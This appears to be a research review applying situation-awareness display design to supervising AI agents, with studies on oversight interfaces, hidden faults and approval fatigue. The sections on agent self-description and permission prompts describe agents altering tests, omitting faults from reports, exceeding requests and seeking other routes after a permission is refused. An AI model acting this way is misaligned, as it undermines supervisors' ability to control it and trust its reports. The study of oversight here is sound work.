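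It would also help if the people who ran the trial had no stake in the design. Even honest designers can favour their own work, because they know which tasks it does well and naturally think those tasks are important. The same concern applies to Koch and colleagues, who evaluated a display from their own research programme. Koch's doctoral dissertation (2010) had already covered observing nurses, designing a display and evaluating it.

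### Testing a display with its own list

Because the display and the test questions both come from the GDTA, the test can favour the new display. If the analysts list "time until the reservoir runs dry", the designer will display it and the researcher will ask about it. Operators with the new display will probably do well on this question, while those with the old one may do badly simply because it never showed the figure.

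The test can show whether a display gets the listed information across to operators, which a display could fail to do even if it contained every item. A defender of the method can also argue that asking about anything else would be pointless, because the list contains what experts say operators need. But good test results don't show that the experts chose the right items.

Displaying Level 2 and Level 3 information directly on the screen also makes awareness harder to measure. When the screen shows "30 minutes until empty", an operator can answer a question about the future by remembering that number. Researchers would count her answer as projection (Level 3), though she may not know why the reservoir is emptying or whether the number is right.

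Hospital research is open to the same objection, even when it doesn't use a GDTA. Before the 2013 trial, Koch, Weir and colleagues studied what nurses needed to know (*Intensive care unit nurses' information needs and recommendations for integrated displays*, 2012). That was sensible preparation, but questions based on those needs would favour a display designed to meet them. The experiment with two patients is less vulnerable because which patient is in more danger doesn't depend on a list of requirements.

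Researchers could reduce the circularity by having a second group of experts, who have seen neither the GDTA nor the display, write half of the questions. They could also include an error in the calculated figures to test whether operators understand them. The most important check is still performance on realistic problems, which raises the question of how closely awareness and performance are related.

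### How well awareness predicts performance

Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but, as Endsley acknowledges, doesn't guarantee it, so the question is how strong the link is.

The most informative estimate of the link between situation awareness and performance comes from a meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021). It covered 678 results from 77 papers, which used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, but individual correlations plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60.

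A correlation of 0.26 is easier to interpret as a comparison between two operators picked at random. If awareness and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the more aware operator also performs better is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π:

| Correlation (r) | Share of variation in performance associated with awareness (r²) | Chance that the more aware operator performs better |
|---|---|---|
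| −0.15 (bottom of the range) | 2% | 45% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.26 (average) | 7% | 58% |
| 0.60 (top of the range) | 36% | 70% |

On average, awareness scores predict who will perform better only slightly better than chance, though they are much more useful in some tasks and useless in others.

Endsley's 2021 figure of 0.46 for SAGAT seems to contradict this, but she averaged only the correlations in each paper that were positive and at least close to statistical significance. She reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined 38 of her 46 papers and found that this filter had excluded 124 of the 241 results in those papers. With every result included, the average correlation was 0.29.

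They are right that the filter made a high average almost inevitable. The typical study had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be close to significant on the test Endsley used, so smaller correlations could not enter the average.

Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if it contained at least one significant correlation, however many it reported. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test in a study with 24 participants would be significant 41% of the time, and at least one of three independent tests would be significant about 80% of the time (1 − 0.59³). Even if awareness had no connection with performance, about 14% of studies with three such tests would get full marks by chance.

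Her reasoning about relevance is still sensible, since knowing the weather won't help a controller with a task that depends only on altitude. But researchers have to decide which questions are relevant before they see the results, because if they pick the significant ones afterwards, no evidence could count against the theory.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and also finds a moderate positive association with performance. The relationship may be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. The same gain in awareness could therefore improve performance more for some teams than for others, which a single correlation can't show.

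The average of 0.26 probably understates the true correlation somewhat, because unreliable measurement weakens correlations. If the awareness test had a reliability of 0.5 and the performance measure 0.7, the usual correction would raise the figure to 0.26 / √(0.5 × 0.7), or 0.44. These reliabilities are only examples, and researchers don't know the real values for most measures of SA.

### What a designer can conclude

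Bakdash and his co-authors warn that a design that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. If a display raised awareness by half a standard deviation, and performance rose as the average correlation between the two predicts, performance would improve by only 0.13 of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small a gain, a trial with two separate groups would need about 930 operators in each. The trials of SA-oriented displays were all far smaller, so a failure to find better performance would have been only weak evidence that the displays don't improve it.

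However, the correlation between awareness and performance across operators is a poor guide to how much a new display will help. It may overstate the benefit, because skilled operators tend to know more and also perform better for other reasons, such as faster reactions. It can also understate the benefit. Suppose nobody using the old display can tell that a reservoir is leaking, while everyone using the new one can. Within each group, all the operators are equally aware of the leak, so awareness can't explain why some perform better than others, even though the new display might prevent every failure.

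The designer therefore has to test the particular decision the display is meant to improve. At the water company, that could mean simulating a burst pipe, recording whether operators switch to another reservoir in time, and asking them during the scenario how long the current supply will last. If they know the answer but switch too late, the problem may be the controls or the training, and more information on the screen is unlikely to help. If they switch in time but can't answer, the display may be letting them act without remembering the figure, and the designer has no reason to change it.

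## Applying the method to the supervision of AI systems

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley extends SA-oriented design to people who work alongside AI systems. They need three kinds of awareness, which a car with automated steering and speed control can illustrate:

- Taskwork SA is awareness of the job itself. For the driver, this means the road, the traffic and the route.
- Agent SA is awareness of the AI system, including what it is doing and how far she can rely on it at the moment. She needs to know, for example, whether the software has detected the cyclist ahead.
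- Teamwork SA is awareness of how she and the system divide the work, such as which of them is responsible for braking.

A driver may see a cyclist clearly and know that the automation is on, yet wrongly believe that it will brake for the cyclist. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains that teamwork SA has become more important because, if tasks can pass back and forth, people have to keep track of who is doing what while they work. When the division of work was fixed, they could learn it once in training.

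### Transparency and explainability

Endsley wants displays to support this awareness mainly through transparency, which means showing what the AI system is doing now and what it will do next. She treats explainability separately because explanations usually concern results the system has already produced.

Suppose the car brakes hard on an empty road. A transparent display would have shown, a moment earlier, that the software had detected an obstacle and was about to brake. An explanation afterwards might reveal that the software had mistaken the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. The explanation comes too late to help the driver respond to the braking, but the driver will know what to expect at the next bridge.

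The National Academies make the same distinction. When people have little time, their decisions depend on the live display, and explanations mostly improve their mental models for later. A doctor with ten minutes to consider a diagnosis could use both the display and the explanations.

Endsley thinks that machine learning makes live displays more necessary. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she argues that people struggle to form a mental model of a system that has no readable rules, and struggle even more to keep that model up to date when the system changes. A driver who has learned which junctions the software handles badly may be wrong after the next update.

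Miller, whose 2021 work the National Academies cite, doubts that people in demanding military jobs could use such a display. He thinks they would be too busy to evaluate the AI system, so they would have to learn about it beforehand, in training and briefings, or review its behaviour afterwards. A study by Vogl and colleagues gives his doubt some support, because the Army aviators they tested understood the situation less well when the display showed them more about the automation.

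### Automated driving in a Tesla

Endsley's worked example is automated driving in a Tesla, in which the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. For an earlier study, she had driven a Model S for six months and recorded her experiences, including confusion about modes and unexpected interactions between them. Her awareness became more variable. It sometimes improved because she was freer to look around, but at other times she was complacent, less engaged or poorly informed about what the autopilot was doing.

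*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists principles for the interface of an automated system and then discusses an evaluation of the Tesla. The table applies those principles to an invented case in which the car is approaching roadworks at 100 km/h and the lane markings are about to end.

| Principle | What the driver needs to know | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|
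| Salience of modes and limits | Which functions are on, and how close they are to their limits | Steering and speed automatic; lane markings ending |
| Understandability | What is it doing? | Following the lorry ahead |
| Transparency | Why is it doing that? | No lane marking detected on the left |
| Predictability | What will it do next? | Steering returns to you in 800 m |
| Support for changes of mode | What will be hers to do after the change? | You steer; speed stays automatic |

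At this speed, 800 metres gives the driver about 29 seconds, slightly more than the 27 drivers often need to recover from a secondary task. Without the information in the last row, a driver who takes the wheel might make a mode error by wrongly assuming that she does or doesn't have to control the speed as well.

The slides include "why" under transparency, although Endsley's later paper associates reasons mainly with explainability. The two are compatible if transparency and explainability differ in when the reason is given. For example, "No lane marking detected" is useful to a driver while she can still act on it.

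Designers can't count on drivers to notice when their own awareness is poor. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% believed that the autopilot improved their SA. But 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on it too much, and 15% described mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley finds these answers at odds and explains them partly by her own experience of driving, in which her awareness was better at some moments and worse at others.

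### The agent transparency model

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014 and expanded it in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). The model sets out what a software agent or robot should tell the person working with it, at three levels based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. One of their examples is a robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers.

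| SAT level | Information about the agent | The supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and plans | Its position, its supplies and the rally point it is heading for |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | The main reason for its present action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Expected time of arrival and use of resources |

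The SAT levels describe information on a display, whereas Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as independent. For example, a designer could show when the robot will arrive without showing the robot's reasons. In an experiment with this robot, people understood its reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when the display covered all three levels. Adding detail about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

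Chen and colleagues also explain how Level 2 information lets people correct an agent. Suppose a planning agent sends a convoy on a long detour because its records show that a bridge is closed. An officer who sees only the route may accept it. If she also sees the constraint "bridge closed" and knows that engineers reopened the bridge that morning, she can tell the agent to ignore that constraint. The 2018 version of the model also covers communication in both directions. For instance, the robot's display also shows what the robot has detected the soldiers doing, so they can see when it has misread them.

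In these systems, the software reports its reasons from a fixed set chosen by the designers. The top "motivator" on the robot's screen comes from the same program that ranks the robot's goals. When a language model describes its reasons in free text, the description is not guaranteed to match what produced its behavior.

### A GDTA fragment for coding agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction. A coding agent, for example, can read a company's software, change it, run tests and put the new version into use. Suppose a programmer supervises four coding agents. The chart below is illustrative and not based on interviews. It shows the programmer's goal, which is to get correct changes into the software without harming anything else, and two decisions the programmer must make.

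| SA level | Where is my attention needed most? | How would this change affect the running service? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perception) | Each agent's task, current step and permissions; files changed; commands run; time since it last made progress | Lines changed; tests added, altered or deleted; test results; other parts of the service that use this code |
| 2 (comprehension) | Whether the work still fits the task; whether two agents' changes conflict; whether an agent is repeating a failed approach | Whether the change removes the cause of a fault or only a symptom; how much of the new code the tests cover |
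| 3 (projection) | Each agent's next action, and whether anyone could undo it; time until that action | Probable effect on customers and their data; time it would take to reverse the change |

The two questions would also suit someone managing four human programmers, so the upper part of the chart does not depend on technology, as the protocol requires.

An ordinary status screen might show all four agents as "running". Three of them are editing private copies of the code, where mistakes do little harm. The fourth will delete an old table of customer records in two minutes, and nobody has made a backup. A display built from the chart would put that agent at the top, because it would show each agent's next action, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon it will happen.

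### Five assumptions behind the method

SA-oriented design grew up around aircraft, control rooms and hospitals, and it relies on conditions that those workplaces mostly satisfy.

| Assumption | Partly automated car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts can interview experienced experts | Yes for driving, less so for supervising the automation | Yes for the underlying work, rarely for supervising agents |
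| Goals are stable | Mostly | Only the most general ones |
| Analysts can list the important states in advance | Mostly | Only in part |
| Instruments report those states truthfully | Mostly, and the driver can also look at the road | For recorded actions, but not for the agent's account of itself |
| There is time to intervene | Often not | Yes, if the agent has to wait |

Analysts can easily find people who have driven for 20 years, but these people know less about supervising automation and may not mention information they have never noticed was missing. Similarly, experienced programmers can describe what makes a code change dangerous, but few people have supervised several coding agents for long, and what they learn may soon be out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that the "same" agent can behave differently after a change to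 its model, instructions, tools or memory. The river at Trois-Rivières presumably changed much less during the ship pilots' careers. Analysts could still use interviews for the taskwork requirements, and work out the agent requirements from logs, incident reports and deliberate tests.

GDTA allows the priority of goals to change but assumes that the goals themselves stay much the same. A driver nearly always wants to arrive safely, legally and on time. Someone using a general-purpose agent may want a bug fixed in the morning and a conference organised in the afternoon, and may discover what she wants only when she sees a first attempt. The agent also creates and revises its own subgoals as it works. A designer can build a permanent display for general goals such as keeping the agent within its authority, but the rest of the goal chart would need to change with the task. The display should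 show the agent's current subgoal beside the user's instruction.

The states that matter to a driver include speed, lane position, nearby traffic and the mode of the automation. Most unusual hazards also appear on or near the road. A general-purpose agent can affect anything its tools can reach, by routes nobody has considered, so no analyst could list every harmful action. Ecological interface design partly addresses this problem by displaying limits instead of events. For example, an agent fixing a payment program might be allowed to change one folder and contact two internal servers, but not to spend money. The supervisor would see any breach of those limits, even if she had never imagined the action that caused it. But an agent can stay within all of them and still write a program that charges customers twice, because no law like the conservation of mass connects permitted actions with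 a good result.

### When the agent describes itself

Instruments misled people in several of the cases above. The light at Three Mile Island went out although the valve was open, and the sensors on Air France 447 iced over. But each of these instruments had a definite physical connection to what it measured, so engineers could find out how it failed and fit a better one. Operators could also compare its readings with those of other instruments that worked differently.

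When software steers a car, the same software produces the screen's picture of surrounding vehicles. If it misses a lorry, the lorry will be missing from the screen too, but the driver can still see it through the windscreen. Someone supervising a coding agent has no comparable direct view and learns about its work almost entirely through records and text.

A supervisor's information about an AI agent comes from sources that differ greatly in quality. The computer system the agent runs on can record the commands the agent executes and the files it changes. These records are close to sensor readings, provided the agent cannot edit them. The agent's summary of what it did is a claim that the supervisor can check against the records. Its account of why it acted, or of what it intends to do next, is much harder to check.

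Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a supervisor who reads it may spot a bad plan in time to stop it. However, the model generates this text in much the same way as its other output, and the text is not a measurement of the computation that leads to an action. It can omit something that influenced the action, or give a sensible reason that played no part in it. Developers have begun to measure how well people or software can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but even a good average would not show that the text is accurate in a particular case.

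Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether to trust it. Lou and colleagues likewise warn that a coherent output may have little evidence behind it. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information led people to rely on automation.

A display built on an agent's self-description can leave the supervisor worse off than having no display. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. A programmer who inspects all the code misses two of the ten, and the agents leave four out of their reports. If she relies on the reports and stops inspecting, she will miss four instead of two. If she uses both, and her misses are independent of the agents' omissions, she will miss an average of 0.8 (10 × 0.2 × 0.4).

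The code, tests and summary that an AI agent produces may well not fail independently. Suppose the agent is asked to allow refunds within 30 days and interprets this as 30 working days. It could write all three on that basis. The tests would pass and the summary would match the code, so three apparently separate indicators would agree and all be wrong. The summary could also influence the supervisor's inspection, because, as Endsley notes, people tend to start from an AI system's recommendation and then look for information that fits it. It would be safer to have someone else write the tests, and to show the supervisor the original request and the changed code before the agent's summary.

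Using a second AI system to check the first has a similar weakness. In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) designs a system of language-model agents to advise air traffic controllers, in which one agent supervises the others. He acknowledges that agents using the same underlying model will probably make related errors, and that a safety-critical system may need different models. He also wants the software to resolve disagreements between agents before they reach the controller. This would spare the controller contradictory advice, but it could hide a useful warning from one agent.

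Awareness also becomes harder to measure. Researchers could check a SAGAT answer to "Which files has the agent changed?" against the computer's records. They could not check an answer to "Why did it change them?" in the same way, because the only record of the reason may be the agent's own account. A supervisor who repeated that account correctly would get full marks even if the account was false.

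Designers can reduce the risk by keeping recorded facts visibly separate from the agent's claims. "Agent reports that all tests pass" should look different from "all 212 tests passed; agent altered 3 of them". The display could also highlight mismatches, such as when the summary describes a change to one file but the records show changes to five. A mismatch would alert the supervisor to a possible problem, much as a mass balance that doesn't add up alerts the operator of a water tank.

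### Time to intervene

Drivers may have only a few seconds to take over, and they get little practice when the automation is good. Endsley's 2018 slides report how far test cars in California travelled between disengagements, meaning occasions when the automation stopped driving or the driver took over. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz cars averaged 4.5 miles and Waymo cars averaged 5,596. At Waymo's rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would face about two disengagements a year, an everyday example of the automation conundrum.

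An agent can carry out many steps before a person has read the first. The National Academies describe operations, such as in computer networks, where nobody expects people to intervene before an error happens. People can still switch the automation off or change its future behavior, and to do so they need to see trends and patterns more than individual actions.

Agents have one advantage over cars, which is that a designer can often make them stop and wait. Unlike a car at 100 km/h, a coding agent can pause before deleting data for as long as the supervisor needs. But if each of four agents paused to ask for approval every three minutes, the supervisor would receive 80 requests an hour, and alert fatigue would be likely. Limiting the pauses to actions that are hard to undo would leave her time to consider each request.

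*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight among several groups for a similar reason. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others watch for problems across many tasks and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report while a developer notices that the software's accuracy has been falling for weeks. Each group makes different decisions, so each would need its own GDTA.

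### Extending the method or replacing it

Endsley presents SA-oriented design as a systematic way to develop transparent displays for AI systems. The National Academies consider its principles a foundation for human interaction with AI, although they rely heavily on her work and list many gaps in the research. Hildebrandt derives ten requirements for the AI system itself, most of them from theories of SA. For example, the system should keep a current picture of events, project future ones and monitor its own reliability.

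Hildebrandt's design shows one way to make the method fit by restricting the agents. They can read data but cannot issue commands to operational systems, and the controller must confirm any urgent action. Air traffic control also suits the method because it has experts, stable goals and radar that works independently of the agents. The software's record of each step makes the system only partly transparent, although Hildebrandt argues that it provides transparency almost automatically. The record shows a language model's inputs and outputs, but not why the model produced those outputs. Hildebrandt rates several types of system by what they could do in principle, so his ratings are not evidence that controllers would be more aware.

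The case for replacing the method rests on doubts about its central idea, that a well-informed person can keep control. Lou and colleagues argue that people and open-ended agents can share an understanding of the situation while the people lose effective oversight. In the refund example, the programmer might approve the agent's mistaken summary and base her next instruction on it. Further communication would reinforce the mistake, and after ten rounds they would agree completely about a program that did the wrong thing. Lou and colleagues support this with reasoning, not experiments, and want to extend the theory of team SA rather than discard it.

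Stanton and Salmon's objection to Endsley's model would lead to a more radical change. If awareness belongs to a system of people and machines, designers should study how information passes between them instead of treating one operator's understanding as the main target. The layered oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose fits this view quite well, although they too say that any new framework must build on earlier research.

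Extending the method seems enough for an agent with a narrow task and few permissions. For a general-purpose agent, the goals and decisions in a GDTA still help designers choose what to show, but the rule that leaves out where information comes from needs to change. That rule works for a pilot, who needs to know her altitude whichever instrument supplies it. With an AI agent, the source can determine whether the supervisor has the information at all, so after listing the requirements, analysts should record what could supply each one and whether the agent can influence that source. "Test results" would then become two entries, one for tests the agent can change and one for tests it can't.

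## What studies of AI supervision interfaces have found

In a typical transparency experiment, an automated system gives advice and the researchers vary how much the display reveals about it. The displays often follow the levels of the agent transparency model, adding the system's reasons first and then its predictions. The researchers check whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice.

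### Transparency experiments

Reviews have found that people can use automation more accurately when the display shows the automation's reasons, without taking longer to decide or reporting more workload. Koen van de Merwe published one such review with Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir in 2024, as part of his dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. The dissertation reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload.

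Studies have found conflicting effects of transparency on workload. In an experiment with several autonomous systems at once, workload fell as transparency rose, while situation awareness and performance improved. But Vogl and colleagues found that workload rose with transparency among the Army aviators they tested.

These experiments differed enough that all three results could be right. Researchers in different fields put different things on a "transparent" display. Reading extra information was also part of the navigators' task, which was to interpret the display, while the aviators already had several other tasks. A designer should therefore test a display on people who are as busy as its real users will be.

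### More text than anyone can read

AI agents built on language models already produce too much information about themselves for a supervisor to follow. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents generated 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents writing continuously would produce roughly 19 to 26 times as much as their supervisor could read. Developers often respond to this data overload by skimming the logs or ignoring them.

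Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what. ParallelPilot, a set of tools based on these interviews, has a screen that shows which tasks depend on others, a log of what each agent has done, and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention.

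Sixteen other developers then had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks, called tickets, with ParallelPilot and another 20 minutes for six tickets in a different project with an ordinary coding assistant. Half used ParallelPilot first. The last five rows are averages of the developers' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
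| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Effort of keeping track of the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The developers could apparently see what was happening but were no better able to act on it. Noticing that an agent has stopped is Level 1 SA, but redirecting it successfully requires knowing what is wrong with its work. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers quick access to the code from the dashboard.

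The 63% increase in speed is impressive, but nobody had to review the code, which is much of a supervisor's job. Long and colleagues only lightly checked that completed tickets matched the code. Participants also watched a five-minute video about planning and monitoring parallel work before using ParallelPilot. Some of the improvement might have come from the video's advice, which they could have followed with ordinary tools.

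### Finding an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's work is wrong. Thirty-six people who knew some Python supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a hidden fault but passed the checks in two. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

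The supervisors fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In the other 43 cases they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Low confidence would therefore have been a poor warning of faulty code.

Time was a better guide to whether participants fixed the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that judged attention by keyboard activity could therefore have mistaken the more careful supervisors for inattentive ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

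Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had done, so either this feedback or practice could explain the improvement.

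A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task immediately before had a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found almost the same success rate for hidden faults that came before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). This comparison is weak because each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. Half of the tasks counted as "before" were therefore in the second round, after participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

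These tasks took minutes, so they hardly test what happens when an agent returns its work after hours alone, when out-of-the-loop syndrome seems most likely. Developers do report signs of it. Fifteen of the 16 in the ParallelPilot trial said before the trial that they had difficulty reconstructing why their agents had made particular decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, does not settle whether long unsupervised work causes the syndrome, because the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks that were easy to review afterwards, and 12 of them worked for the same company.

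### Watching an agent use a website

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people supervise a web-browsing agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors, such as one with a box already ticked to share the visitor's data. Twenty-two participants, who did not know what the study was about, did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. They watched recordings of Operator with its written plan beside the screen, and could pause the video or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

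People generally avoided manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. With the ticked box, 33% avoided it alone and 80% when supervising. Tang and colleagues report better avoidance under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the task when Operator did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation.

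Operator's own caution explains much of the result. In an earlier test without supervisors, it had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations unaided and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants' results as supervisors divide along the same line:

| What Operator did when tested alone | Avoidance by people working alone | Avoidance by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation (11 designs) | 70 to 100% | 91 to 100% |
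| Stopped to ask (5 designs) | 20 to 46% | 25 to 82% |

Across those five designs, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision therefore helped somewhat when the decision was left to a person, but it looked most reliable where the agent needed no help. Each rate comes from about a dozen people, so the figures for individual designs are rough.

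Tang and colleagues also report that supervision caused attentional tunneling. Several participants said they had looked only at the product or browser tab that Operator chose. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

Tunneling is a believable explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. If everyone answered for every task, the difference is about 12 answers out of 176 in each condition, which could well be chance. The study did not use eye tracking to show where people looked. Participants were also watching a video, so they could not scroll down or open another tab. Some of what looks like tunneling may simply have been missing information, which calls for a different remedy. An overview of the options the agent had rejected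 would help in either case.

The display gave participants a lot to read, but the written plan left out the reasons they wanted for Operator's choices, and thirteen had to guess them. Eight described switching back and forth between the plan and the screen, often missing actions as they did so.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Researchers often call the resulting alert fatigue "approval fatigue". Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts the agent or wants it to have more freedom.

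*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, since otherwise it could prompt them hundreds of times in one session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

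The reports show how approval can fail but not how often, because they don't include counts of the prompts that users read properly or the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm. To measure approval fatigue, researchers could plant a few dangerous requests among many safe ones and compare how many of the dangerous ones people approve early and late in a session.

Designers have several ways to reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares them:

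| Approach | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow this kind of action | Very few prompts | Quietly increases what the agent can do unchecked |
| Allow anything inside a sandbox (a sealed-off area) | Few prompts, limited damage | Works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly |
| Approve the whole plan once | One decision with more context | The agent may depart from the plan |
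| Ask only about risky actions | Few prompts, closer control | Software has to judge the risk, and no product used this method when the comparison appeared |

The comparison also finds that most products show the user a raw command on a single line, which gives her less useful information than almost any other format. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. For example, "Delete 40 files, no backup" states a consequence that the command itself may not show. This is SA-oriented design on a small scale, because it gives the user Level 2 and Level 3 information for her decision.

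Better permission prompts would still not catch agents that do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. Several practitioners had seen this happen. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) traces the problem to delegation itself, since a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. An agent with permission to edit a folder can rewrite all of it without triggering a prompt, even if the user wanted only one line changed. Refusing a permission request may not stop an agent either, because agents often look for another way to do the same thing.

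### How the studies measured awareness

Researchers have seldom directly measured what supervisors of AI systems know. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used SART, the self-rating method. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles or drones approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both.

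Participants rated their awareness lower with the drone, where hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, than with the car, where they could come from eight positions at one height. A busier scene alone lowers a SART score, but Wang and colleagues also analyzed the parts of the score separately and found that ratings of understanding were also lower with the drone.

The result for the vest is harder to interpret. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, and their workload did not increase. The vibrations might have told them more about where the danger was, or they might have felt surer because they had only one simple signal to follow. Wang and colleagues considered SAGAT impractical because freezing such short trials would disrupt them. But after each trial, participants also reported the hazards they had perceived. Comparing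 those reports with the simulator's record would test at least their Level 1 SA.

*AgentGUI* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge. Eight people answered timed questions about what an agent had done, using either a new interface or an existing dashboard. They could look at the interface while they answered, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information, so it measured how well they could find and understand facts in the record, not whether they would have noticed a problem during the run.

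| Study | Participants | Objective measures | Self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 16 | Tickets completed, agents in use | Awareness, effort, control |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Hidden faults fixed, time, eye and body measurements | Confidence, thoroughness, workload |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Manipulations avoided | Whether they noticed a manipulation |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | Speed and accuracy of answers | Workload |
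| Wang and colleagues | 18 | None in the main analysis | Awareness (SART), workload |

None of these five studies used SAGAT, and none describes a GDTA. ParallelPilot's designers began with interviews, but they used them to identify working practices, such as keeping logs, rather than the information needed for each decision. Their tool helped developers least with redirecting agents, and a GDTA might have led the designers to ask what a developer must know to do that.

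### Can human supervision scale?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current AI agents make their human supervisors less able to oversee them. Agents can act in too many ways for tests to cover in advance, so someone has to watch them as they run. The supervisor has to follow the plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences while trying to do her own work. As she relies on the agent more, she gets less practice in the skills she needs to catch its mistakes. Her careless approvals may then become training data, so that later systems learn from poor supervision.

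Some researchers want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers could add pauses at important points and design displays that help people regain situation awareness. Employers could rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the task they supervise.

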